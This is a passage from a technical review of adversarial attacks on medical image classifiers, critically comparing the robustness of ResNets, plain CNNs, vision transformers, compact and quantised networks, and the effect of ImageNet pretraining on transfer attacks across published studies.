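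The other is the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, with 23.6 million parameters. It has 16 blocks of three layers each, plus a first and a last layer, so cutting it to 10, 6 and 2 blocks would give 32, 20 and 8 layers. Rodriguez writes in his dissertation that the team began with a publicly available ImageNet ResNet-50 and gradually removed layers, which suggests they used this design but doesn't quite settle the question. The natural place to check is the team's public GitHub repository, drodriguez3/MedicalDLM-Complexity-AdvRobust.

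Even under the ImageNet reading, ResNet-8 has fewer parameters than CBR-LargeT. If the team kept two of ResNet-50's widest blocks, with 512 channels inside and 2,048 at the output, the first would have about 3.6 million weights and the second about 4.5 million. The whole network, including the first and last layers, would have about 8.1 million, and using narrower blocks instead would make it smaller.

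Under either design, CBR-LargeT scored 88.4% on attacked X-rays, while a network with fewer parameters scored 15.1%. The study can't show that a lower parameter count makes a network more robust. A claim about depth fits the results better, but only for the shallowest networks.

### Other differences between the networks

CBR-LargeT also has no shortcut connections, and its filters cover 7 × 7 pixels, while most ResNet filters cover 3 × 3 or less. After each of its five layers, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and halves the height and width. Pooling could block part of a perturbation, because changes to the smaller values in a window have no effect unless one of them becomes the largest. Wide filters could average out pixel-to-pixel changes if the filter weights vary smoothly. Rodriguez and colleagues did not test either possibility.

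The shortcuts, or skip connections, are not an obvious cause of the weakness either. Paschali and colleagues found that they contributed to robustness in segmentation, where a network outlines structures instead of naming a diagnosis. Segmentation differs enough from classification that the result may not carry over.

The team included only CBR-LargeT from the CBR family, but using more of the family would allow a cleaner test of size. Attacking CBR-LargeW, CBR-Small and CBR-Tiny would vary the parameter count almost eightfold at a fixed depth of four layers. Comparing CBR-LargeW with CBR-LargeT would show the effect of one extra layer at almost the same parameter count.

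The study doesn't test pretraining, because Raghu and colleagues had found that it adds little to clean accuracy. But pretraining can affect robustness without changing accuracy, and most hospitals would fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50, which might be more or less fragile than the one in the table.

### Did the attacks work on CBR-LargeT?

ResNet-50's 0.8% on X-rays is normal for an undefended network. Benz and colleagues found 0.5% for an ImageNet ResNet-50 at the same ε. Surprisingly, CBR-LargeT, also undefended, still classified 88.4% of the X-rays correctly.

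On the two-class tasks, PGD was hardly more effective than FGSM against CBR-LargeT. Its 19 extra gradient computations lowered the network's accuracy by a further 0.5 points on X-rays and 0.2 on dermoscopy, compared with 9.6 and 13.0 points for ResNet-8. One explanation is that CBR-LargeT's loss is almost linear within the small range of allowed perturbations, so one step is already close to the best attack, which would be a sign of real robustness. The other is gradient masking, where neither attack gets a useful gradient.

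Large logits alone are unlikely to have caused masking here, because the attacks were targeted. With two classes, the gradient of the loss for the target class is

∇ₓL(x, target) = p(true) · (∇ₓz(true) − ∇ₓz(target))

The attacker moves against this gradient. When the logits are large and the prediction is correct, p(true) is almost exactly 1, so the gradient doesn't vanish as it did in the earlier untargeted example.

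This protection depends on how the software computes the loss. All five networks end in a softmax layer. If the attack used that layer's probabilities instead of the logits, a target probability rounded to zero could again leave the attack without a gradient. The paper names the attack library, CleverHans, but doesn't specify which values the attack used.

The OCT result is somewhat reassuring. PGD lowered CBR-LargeT's accuracy by 10 points more than FGSM did, so the network's gradients were useful on that task. But its 78.4% accuracy may still overstate its robustness, because the attack on these four-class scans was targeted. Rodriguez and colleagues report no check for gradient masking. Running Square Attack, or PGD on the difference between the logits, would take little compute and would test whether CBR-LargeT is as robust as it appears.

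### Results after adversarial training

The team also trained the four ResNets, but not CBR-LargeT, on images attacked with PGD. They started with the weights from standard training and continued until the networks stopped improving. The table gives Rodriguez and colleagues' results without standard deviations.

| Task and attack | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
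| X-ray, none | 94.0% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 89.9% |
| X-ray, PGD, ε = 10 | 82.1% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Dermoscopy, none | 88.1% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Dermoscopy, PGD, ε = 1 | 82.4% | 74.5% | 80.0% | 74.9% |
| OCT, none | 78.1% | 71.0% | 62.8% | 88.7% |
| OCT, PGD, ε = 4 | 47.3% | 62.6% | 57.1% | 68.0% |

Every ResNet became much more robust but less accurate on clean images. The gains in robustness over the standard versions at these values of ε exceeded 60 points on X-rays, 73 on dermoscopy and 46 on OCT. The networks' ranking now depended on the task. ResNet-8 scored 21 points higher than ResNet-50 on X-rays but 21 points lower on OCT.

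Rodriguez and colleagues propose that, among adversarially trained networks, the one with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust, or the least complex one if clean accuracies are similar. This rule correctly predicts the most robust network on each of the three tasks, which is unsurprising because the team derived it from these results. However, it fails to rank the other networks correctly. On X-rays, ResNet-50 had the second-highest clean accuracy but the lowest robust accuracy, and the same was true of ResNet-8 on OCT.

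Some of the variation may come from the training procedure. ResNet-32 reached only 62.8% on unaltered OCT scans, so its training may have gone badly. The training attacks were also weak for their nominal ε. They took seven steps of ε/10 on X-rays and five on the other tasks, so each pixel could move at most 0.7ε on X-rays and 0.5ε on the others. With a random start, only about 35% of pixels on X-rays and 25% on the other tasks could reach the more harmful edge of their range, whereas all pixels could in the 20-step test attack.

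Training and test strengths didn't match either. The team trained the X-ray networks at ε = 3 but reported their results at ε = 10, and trained the OCT networks at ε = 10 but reported their results at ε = 4. The X-ray results therefore partly measure how well each network withstands attacks stronger than those it was trained on. According to the author contributions, David Rodriguez built and attacked the standard networks and Tapsya Nayak the adversarially trained ones, so small differences in their procedures could affect comparisons between the two tables.

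### Saliency maps and projected boundaries

Rodriguez and colleagues used two kinds of picture to explain why CBR-LargeT was more robust. CBR-LargeT's saliency maps, the first kind, were concentrated on the parts of the image that matter for the diagnosis, while ResNet-50's were scattered over irrelevant areas. The team inferred that ResNet-50 relies more on non-robust features, patterns only weakly correlated with the diagnosis. These patterns can improve clean accuracy, but a small perturbation can easily change them.

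The maps are weak evidence for this. The team shows examples but reports no measurement of how well they match the diseased areas. It also interprets similar observations in opposite ways. When CBR-LargeT's maps changed little under attack, the team took this as a sign of robust features, but when some of ResNet-50's maps also changed little, it attributed this to non-robust features. More concentrated maps also didn't always mean a more robust network. After adversarial training, ResNet-50's maps were more concentrated than ResNet-8's, but ResNet-8 was more robust on X-rays and dermoscopy.

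The other pictures show where each network separates the classes. The team took the output of each network's last fully connected layer for every image and used t-SNE to place the images on a flat map with similar ones close together. They coloured the map with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the images around it. ResNet-50's images crowded along the borders between colours, while CBR-LargeT's were more spread out. The team concluded that ResNet-50 has a more complex decision boundary with images closer to it, so a smaller perturbation can push an image across.

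However, t-SNE mainly preserves which items are neighbours and distorts the distances between them, so distances on two separate maps aren't comparable. The nearest-neighbour classifier draws the borders on these maps, and they may differ from the network's own. The team acknowledges that flattening the data loses information. Their other results also count against the explanation, because adversarial training made the mapped boundaries more complicated but the networks more robust. An attack such as FAB could measure the relevant distance directly by estimating the smallest perturbation that changes each image's classification.

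### The advice to choose the smallest adequate model

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend choosing the least complex of the candidates with similar clean accuracy. A developer who followed this advice by parameter count would choose ResNet-8 over CBR-LargeT, but ResNet-8 was far more fragile on all three tasks. Choosing by depth would work for these five networks. But depth was only one of several differences between them, so the study is weak evidence that ResNet-20 would be safer than ResNet-50. The results better support the narrower advice to include a plain shallow network among the candidates and attack all of them before choosing. Running PGD with 20 steps on a few hundred images takes little compute compared with training the networks.

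The advice also hasn't been tested on pretrained networks. Adversarial training is another option for hospitals with the resources for it. With this training, even the worst of the four ResNets on attacked X-rays kept 61.1% accuracy at ε = 10, ten times the perturbation that nearly eliminated the accuracy of its standard version.

### Follow-up work

In his dissertation, Rodriguez extended the comparison to everyday photographs, replacing CBR-LargeT with a plain convolutional network called CNN6. He used CIFAR-10 with all ten classes and with only two or four, to check whether the small number of classes in medical tasks explained the earlier results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

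| Test | CNN6 | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, none | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| 2 classes, PGD, ε = 2 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 63.0 | 57.7 | 52.9 |
| 4 classes, none | 97.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| 4 classes, PGD, ε = 2 | 76.0 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| 10 classes, none | 89.7 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| 10 classes, FGSM, ε = 1 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
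| 10 classes, PGD, ε = 1 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 65.7 |

In the two-class results, robustness declines steadily with depth, a pattern the medical data do not show as steadily. The results also suggest that the decline is not specific to medical images, which makes it harder to reconcile with the usual finding that larger networks are more robust on everyday photographs.

The ten-class results show a problem with the attack. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, but accuracy under PGD was 8 points higher for CNN6 and 10 points higher for ResNet-8. A likely reason is that PGD targeted the least likely of the ten classes and often failed to reach it, while the cruder FGSM step pushed images into some other wrong class. Gradient masking could also be responsible. If we take the lower of the two results for each network, the four ResNets are within 3 points of each other, and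 only CNN6 stands out.

On handwritten digits, Rodriguez found that all the networks were similarly robust with two or ten classes, but that the simpler networks were more robust with four. Attacks on the digits also required much larger perturbations than attacks on the medical images. He points out that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that medical images are easy to attack because they are simple, since digits are even simpler.

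The dissertation reuses the medical experiments, so it isn't an independent replication, and no other team appears to have repeated the comparison between CBR-LargeT and ResNets. The closest later work, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025), benchmarks different networks on dermoscopy images and reports that MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 were exceptionally difficult to defend. Both have fewer parameters than CBR-LargeT but many more layers.

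## Comparisons across compact networks, standard CNNs and vision transformers

Rodriguez and colleagues attacked plain and residual networks, but hospitals can choose from many other architectures. Four medical studies each ran the same attacks on several other networks with standard training. The most convincing difference in robustness they found was between a vision transformer and two convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images of cancer tissue, but those networks also differed in pretraining and probably in size.

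In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) tested seven CNNs on three kinds of image, including chest X-rays. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked a transformer and two CNNs on microscope slides of tumours. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* compares five CNNs on images of skin lesions. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested two transformers and a small CNN on images of blood cells that may contain malaria parasites.

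| Images | Network | Parameters | Starting weights | Before attack | Attack, ε | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Seven CNNs | 8 million or more | ImageNet | 98.4% on average | Universal, 10.1/255 | 49% to 80% of answers changed |
| Kidney tumours | ResNet-50 | 24 million | ImageNet | AUC 96.0 | PGD, 0.38/255 | AUC 42.9 |
| Kidney tumours | ViT | about 86 million | Larger image set | AUC 95.8 | PGD, 0.38/255 | AUC 82.7 |
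| Skin lesions | MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | Not given | 85.2% | PGD, 4/255 | 0.3% |
| Skin lesions | EfficientNet-B2 | 7.7 million | Not given | 88.0% | PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet-121 | 8 million | Not given | 89.5% | PGD, 4/255 | 0.5% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 24 million | Not given | 88.9% | PGD, 4/255 | 0.9% |
| Skin lesions | ConvNeXt | Not given | Not given | 87.7% | PGD, 4/255 | 15.2% |
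| Blood cells | MobileNetV3 | 1.5 million | ImageNet | 96.3% | PGD, 7.7/255 | 0.0% |
| Blood cells | ViT-Tiny | 5.5 million | ImageNet | Not given | PGD, 7.7/255 | 0.0% |
| Blood cells | Swin-Tiny, 8-bit | 28 million | ImageNet | 98.0% | PGD, 7.7/255 | 0.0% |

Most parameter counts are for the standard version of each network, because the studies rarely report their own. The ε values for tumours and blood cells assume that intensities run from 0 to 1. Rows from different studies aren't comparable, since the largest ε is more than 25 times the smallest. The skin and blood-cell attacks were so strong that almost every network's score fell to about zero, so those results are little help in judging which network is more robust.

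### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. The attacker computes it once and then needs no further computation for each new patient. Hirano and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of their networks on skin lesions (seven classes), OCT scans (four) and chest X-rays (two). To attack a network, they started with a blank pattern ρ, took training images in random order, and added a small FGSM step for each:

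ρ ← Π(ρ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + ρ, y)))

As in PGD, α is the step size and Π enforces the limit. A step for one image may undo a step that works on another, so the pattern builds up mainly in directions that raise the loss on many images. The L∞ limits are about 9.5/255 for skin lesions, 15.2/255 for OCT and 10.1/255 for X-rays, roughly ten times the 1/255 that is usually enough when the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image. The team also made patterns with an L2 limit.

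The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of test images whose predicted class changes. The parameter counts include the ImageNet output layer, which the team replaced.

| Network | Parameters | Skin, L∞ | Skin, L2 | OCT, L∞ | OCT, L2 | X-ray, L∞ | X-ray, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | 82.9 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14 million | 84.2 | 93.8 | 72.3 | 50.3 | 71.3 | 67.6 |
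| Inception-v3 | 24 million | 90.0 | 92.2 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 87.9 | 91.9 | 74.8 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56 million | 90.3 | 94.5 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 86.4 | 87.6 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| VGG19 | 144 million | 87.0 | 89.2 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 49.3 | 49.3 |

Random patterns of the same size changed at most 17% of answers. Hirano and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depended very little on architecture, and most of the table supports this. On OCT scans, however, the networks' similar results are partly due to the measure. The test set has equal numbers of four classes, so a pattern that makes a network give every patient the same diagnosis changes about 75% of its answers. With L∞, all seven networks were within 3 points of that figure. A weaker pattern might have revealed differences between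 them.

Under attack on X-rays, VGG16 and VGG19 were more accurate than Inception-v3, but they gave almost every patient the same diagnosis. Because the two classes were equally common, this produced a fooling rate of about 50%, while Inception-v3 got about 80% of the X-rays wrong. The VGG networks' higher accuracy is misleading as a sign of robustness, since a classifier that ignores the X-ray has no diagnostic value either.

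The size of these VGG networks is also uncertain. Most of VGG's weights are in fully connected layers designed for images of 224 × 224 pixels, and the pretrained layers wouldn't fit the 299 × 299 images the team used. The usual solution is to drop these layers, which would leave about 15 million parameters in VGG16 and 20 million in VGG19. With those sizes, the fooling rate for L∞ attacks on skin lesion images would rise almost in order of model size, from 82.9% for DenseNet-121 to 90.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2. But the pattern disappears for L2 attacks, where only Inception-ResNet-v2 had a higher fooling rate than the two small DenseNets.

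Architecture mattered more when the attack targeted a particular diagnosis. A pattern meant to make skin lesions look like melanoma succeeded on 40.4% of images with VGG16 and 64.6% with VGG19, but on at least 90% with each of the other five networks. A pattern meant to make OCT scans look normal succeeded on 32% to 42% of images with the VGG and DenseNet networks and about 85% with the others. About 25% of scans counted as successes without any attack, so the pattern barely affected VGG16. The more resistant networks include the smallest in the study, so these results don't consistently favour large or small networks.

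The patterns also transferred poorly to other architectures. Those computed on Inception-v3 changed about 45% of the other networks' predictions on skin lesions, 10% on X-rays and 2% on OCT scans. An attacker with the target's weights may not need medical images, though. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) computed universal perturbations from everyday photographs, and these also worked against fine-tuned medical networks.

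### How a vision transformer processes an image

A CNN slides small filters across the image, so its first layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, such as edges and fine texture. A standard vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224 × 224 colour image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 intensity values, which a single linear layer converts into a vector called a token. The network adds position information to each token and passes all the tokens through a series of attention layers.

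In each attention layer, the network computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then replaces token i with a weighted sum of all the values:

new tokenᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight wᵢⱼ is large when the query from patch i matches the key from patch j. For example, if a patch's scores for three patches are 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Real networks run several of these calculations in parallel and add other layers between them. In a transformer, any patch can influence any other in one layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers to combine information from opposite sides of an image.

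This design could make a transformer less sensitive to attack if the model relies less on the fine pixel-to-pixel patterns that perturbations change. But attention can also spread a change in one patch to the whole image, and an attacker can alter both the values and the attention weights that combine them. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) notes that attackers have exploited this property. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which network is more robust.

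### A transformer and two CNNs on tumour slides

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a ViT to identify three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. They divided each slide into square tiles, took 100 at random and averaged the networks' predictions over them. They also trained the networks to distinguish two types of stomach cancer. The networks performed about equally well on unaltered slides, with AUCs of 96.0 and 95.8 on kidney cancer and 78.2 and 76.8 on stomach cancer.

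PGD reduced ResNet-50's AUC much more than the ViT's. On kidney cancer, ResNet-50's AUC fell to 91.9, 74.9 and 42.9 at ε = 0.06/255, 0.19/255 and 0.38/255, while the ViT's fell to 94.4, 90.8 and 82.7. On stomach cancer, ResNet-50's AUC fell to 0.0 at the largest ε, which means it ranked every pair of patients from different classes in the wrong order.

The team also measured how often attacks succeeded on 450 individual tiles. They included BiT, a CNN similar to ResNet-50 but pretrained on more images, to check whether pretraining or size could explain the ViT's advantage. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, where a lower rate means a more robust network.

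| ε | PGD, ResNet-50 | PGD, BiT | PGD, ViT | AutoAttack, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, BiT | AutoAttack, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06/255 | 14.4 | 16.2 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.19/255 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 44.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.38/255 | 50.2 | 45.6 | 14.4 | 48.7 | 56.9 | 13.3 |
| 25.5/255 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 58.0 | 55.8 |

The difference at the three small values is large, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues claim in their abstract. PGD succeeded on 14.4% of tiles both against ResNet-50 at 0.06/255 and against the ViT at 0.38/255, so the attacker needed about six times the perturbation to reach the same success rate against the ViT.

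At ε = 25.5/255 the advantage disappears. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, had the same success rates as AutoAttack at this ε, probably because both attacks skip tiles that the network already misclassifies and both fooled it on all the others. If so, none of the three networks had any robustness left. The team considers this ε less relevant because the noise is close to visible, but a doctor who viewed three tiles at many attack strengths began to notice it only at about 33/255 for the ViT and 48/255 for ResNet-50. The team tested nothing between 0.38/255 and 25.5/255, so we don't know how quickly the advantage disappears within the range that most other medical studies use.

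The ViT had smaller gradients than ResNet-50, which could indicate gradient masking, but masking probably doesn't explain the ViT's greater robustness. At 0.38/255, Square Attack succeeded on 24.0% of tiles against ResNet-50 and 3.1% against the ViT. FAB, which isn't affected by the scale of the logits, succeeded on 44.4% and 12.0%, respectively.

The team attributes the ViT's robustness to its features containing less fine detail. As evidence, they report that perturbations computed against the ViT followed the borders of its patches. They also found that the ViT's internal features separated the cancer types more clearly and kept more of that structure under attack. The clearer separation may contribute to the ViT's robustness, but the structure's persistence under attack could simply be another sign that the attack failed.

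The study did not match the networks for size or give their parameter counts, but the ViT's output of 768 numbers per image suggests the standard base version, which has about 86 million parameters. That is more than three times as many as ResNet-50 has, so a high parameter count evidently did not prevent the ViT from being the more robust network here. The ViT also had more pretraining than ResNet-50, and BiT only partly controls for this because it is a CNN.

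Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also say that larger models were more vulnerable, except for the ViT, and cite Ma and colleagues in support. The claim is based on BiT, which did worse than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack but better under Square Attack and, at two of the three small values of ε, under PGD. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues say BiT has more parameters but also call it ResNet50-v2, and the standard network of that name is almost the same size as ResNet-50.

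The ViT's advantage also depended on standard training. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 had a higher AUC than the ViT on kidney cancer at all three small values of ε, such as 93.2 versus 90.6 at ε = 0.38/255.

### Compact networks on skin lesions

MobileNet and EfficientNet save parameters by splitting each convolution in two. A standard layer with 3 × 3 filters, 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights. A depthwise separable layer first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel, which takes 2,304 weights, and then mixes the channels, which takes another 65,536 weights, for a total of about a ninth as many.

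*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* tests compact networks and standard CNNs on 660 test images of benign and malignant skin lesions. Under PGD at 4/255, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B2, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 each classified between zero and six images correctly. Accuracy was higher under FGSM, but the ranking didn't follow model size. ResNet-50 kept 65.0% accuracy, EfficientNet-B2 56.4%, MobileNetV2 55.9% and DenseNet-121 47.9%.

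ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers, kept 15.2% under PGD. The benchmark does not specify which version of ConvNeXt it used, and the standard ones range from under 30 million parameters to several hundred million. It also runs only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack and the cross-entropy version of PGD, which makes gradient masking harder to rule out. Each result comes from a single training run.

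The results after adversarial training contain a more serious problem. ResNet-50's accuracy was 60.2% on unaltered images but 82.7% under FGSM. EfficientNet-B2's rose from 46.5% to 80.8%, and DenseNet-121's also rose. Properly measured, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may choose to leave the image unaltered. Batch normalisation may be responsible, since a network that learns its averages from attacked images may rescale unaltered ones incorrectly. ConvNeXt's normalisation computes averages separately for each image, and its accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.3% on unaltered images to 81.2% under FGSM.

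This could also explain part of ConvNeXt's lead after adversarial training, when it kept 73.8% under the reduced AutoAttack, compared with 47.0% for the next-best network, DenseNet-121. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 kept only 0.2% and 7.4%, and the benchmark suggests that their depthwise separable convolutions make them fragile. But ConvNeXt also uses depthwise convolutions, so they can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against compact networks.

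### Quantised networks for malaria microscopy

Quantisation makes a network's file smaller without removing any parameters. Networks normally store each weight as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes. Quantisation to 8 bits (INT8) rounds each weight to one of 256 evenly spaced values, so each weight takes one byte. If the weights in a layer run from −0.51 to 0.51, the spacing is 0.004. A weight of 0.1234 is rounded to 31 steps, which the software reads back as 0.124.

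Hasan and colleagues quantised Swin-Tiny, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread. Quantisation shrank the file from 110.1 MB to 27.9 MB, and accuracy on unaltered blood cell images stayed at about 98%. The network still had about 28 million parameters, so a claim that small networks are more robust because they have fewer parameters does not directly apply to a quantised copy of a large one.

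The team expected rounding to protect the network by disrupting the gradient. Under FGSM, the quantised Swin-Tiny kept 68% accuracy, compared with 15% for the original. But 20 steps of PGD at about 7.7/255 reduced the quantised version's accuracy to 0.0%. The team concludes that the apparent protection was gradient masking, since the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

That explanation doesn't fit the procedure they describe. According to their printed algorithm, they computed every gradient on the original 32-bit network and tested the same altered images on both versions, so rounding couldn't have masked the gradients. The two versions also had nearly identical internal features, with a similarity of 0.987 out of 1, so a gap of 53 points on the same images would be surprising. ViT-Tiny showed no such gap, and both versions fell to about 61% under FGSM at the largest ε. The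 FGSM result for Swin-Tiny therefore needs checking against the team's public code.

The study can't show how quantisation affects a compact CNN, because the team quantised only linear layers and MobileNetV3 consists mainly of convolutions. The model's file size stayed at 6.21 MB and its accuracy at 96.26%, so the "INT8" version was probably almost the same network as the original.

Transfer attacks from MobileNetV3 were much less effective. At a perturbation size of about 25.5/255, the original Swin-Tiny kept 82% accuracy and the quantised version 81%. MobileNetV3 is very different from Swin-Tiny, so an attacker who used another transformer as the surrogate might do better, but the team didn't test this.

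### Separating architecture from size

An older study of everyday photographs shows that comparisons across architectures can be misleading. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks ranging from 0.5 to 89 million parameters. For each network, they searched for the smallest ε at which iterative FGSM could change the prediction for a correctly classified image to a randomly chosen wrong class. They found the same trends on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

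AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 both have about 60 million parameters. AlexNet has 8 layers and keeps most of its weights in fully connected ones, while ResNet-v2-152 spreads its weights over 152 layers. Su and colleagues fitted a line to six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, including these two:

smallest ε ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate)

AlexNet misclassifies 43.1% of unaltered photographs, so the line gives a perturbation of 0.038, or about 9.6/255 if intensities run from 0 to 1. ResNet-v2-152 misclassifies 22.2%, which gives 0.018, or about 4.7/255. The attacker needs about half the perturbation against ResNet-v2-152. The two networks are the same size, so architecture, accuracy or both must explain the difference.

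Other pairs among the same 18 networks seem to support opposite conclusions about size. MobileNet-0.50-160 has about 1.4 million parameters and nearly the same accuracy as AlexNet, but it was more vulnerable on every measure, which suggests that larger networks are more robust. NASNet has 89 million parameters and was the most accurate of the 18, but it was much less robust than AlexNet, which suggests the opposite. Both pairs differ in architecture as well as size, so neither can show the effect of size alone.

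Comparisons within one family are more informative, because Su and colleagues found that robustness varied more between families than within them. Deeper networks were slightly more robust in the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, even though they were also more accurate. Parameter count mostly rose with depth, from 25.7 to 60.6 million in the ResNets for instance, so either could explain the small gain. Among the medical ResNets that Rodriguez and colleagues trained from random weights, the shallowest was the most robust under PGD.

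Of the four medical studies, only the one by Hirano and colleagues includes networks of different sizes from the same family. With L∞ patterns, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169 differed by at most 1.3 points on any of the three tasks, and VGG16 and VGG19 by at most 0.7. The only large difference was with L2 patterns on OCT scans, where the fooling rate was 68.8% for DenseNet-121 and 50.3% for the larger DenseNet-169. The study reports one result for each network, so this gap could be due to a particular training run or perturbation rather than size.

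## The effect of ImageNet weights, apart from size

Comparisons between architectures can't isolate the effect of starting weights, but Bortsova and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied only those weights. On fundus photographs and chest X-rays, attacks transferred far better between two networks initialized with ImageNet weights than between two initialized randomly. On lymph-node slides, attacks transferred better between the randomly initialized networks. These results apply to attackers who lack the target's weights. There is much less evidence on whether ImageNet weights make a network easier to fool for an attacker who has full access.

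### Matched and mixed pairs

Bortsova and colleagues used two standard CNNs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. For each task they trained each network four times, twice from ImageNet weights and twice from random weights, so that they could attack a target using a surrogate of either kind. The tasks were to detect referable retinopathy in fundus photographs, to label 14 conditions on chest X-rays, and to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes in small patches of microscope slides. These tasks had about 39,000, 44,000 and 147,000 images, respectively, for training and validation.

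The team attacked with untargeted FGSM and 20-step PGD at ε = 0.02, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1 (about 2.6/255). This was the largest ε they tested that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. As a control, they randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, and the shuffled perturbations changed the AUC by no more than a point. The table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over the two attacks and the two architectures.

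| Architectures | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Fundus | X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 94 | 78 | 87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 86 | 75 | 87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0 | 31 | 61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 44 | 48 | 41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 63 | 63 | 60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 80 | 55 | 71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 24 | 50 | 75 |
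| Different | Random | Random | 55 | 64 | 71 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 86 | 59 | 75 |

Guessing would score 50. The pretrained fundus networks fell to 0 even though the attacker never used their weights.

On fundus photographs and X-rays, pretrained pairs were more vulnerable than randomly initialized pairs in all eight combinations of attack, target and surrogate architecture. On lymph-node patches, the opposite held about as consistently. The team does not report how much results varied between training runs, so differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

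### Why similar networks share weaknesses

A linear classifier shows why similarity matters to a transfer attack. Suppose the target has weights w and the surrogate has weights v. To lower the score of a diseased image, the attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of v, which changes the target's score by

−ε · (w₁·sign(v₁) + … + w_d·sign(v_d))

If the target's weights all have the same absolute value, and the signs of w and v agree on a share s of the pixels, a transfer attack lowers the score by (2s − 1) times as much as a white-box attack does. In the earlier linear example, the diseased image had a score of 4, and a white-box attack at 1/255 could lower it by 5.9. The target is equally fragile whatever the value of s, but a transfer attack of the same size has no effect on the score if the signs agree on half the pixels, lowers it by 1.2 at 60% agreement, and lowers it by 4.7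 at 90%, which is enough to change the diagnosis.

Bortsova and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining brings the decision boundaries of two deep networks closer together, so an image pushed across one boundary probably crosses the other too. One possible reason is that pretrained networks of the same architecture start from identical weights, so they may learn similar features. Another is that pretrained networks may retain features from ImageNet, which networks of different architectures could share.

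In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 on the CheXpert X-rays and compared networks layer by layer using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. The score is 1 when two layers represent a set of images in the same way and close to 0 when their representations are unrelated.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Two networks from ImageNet | Two networks from random weights | Fine-tuned network and its ImageNet original |
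|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| First group of blocks | 0.82 | 0.009 | 0.46 |
| Second group | 0.61 | 0.0004 | 0.29 |
| Third group | 0.41 | 0.0004 | 0.19 |
| Fourth group | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Two fine-tuned networks had much in common, especially in their lower layers, while two trained from random weights had almost nothing in common.

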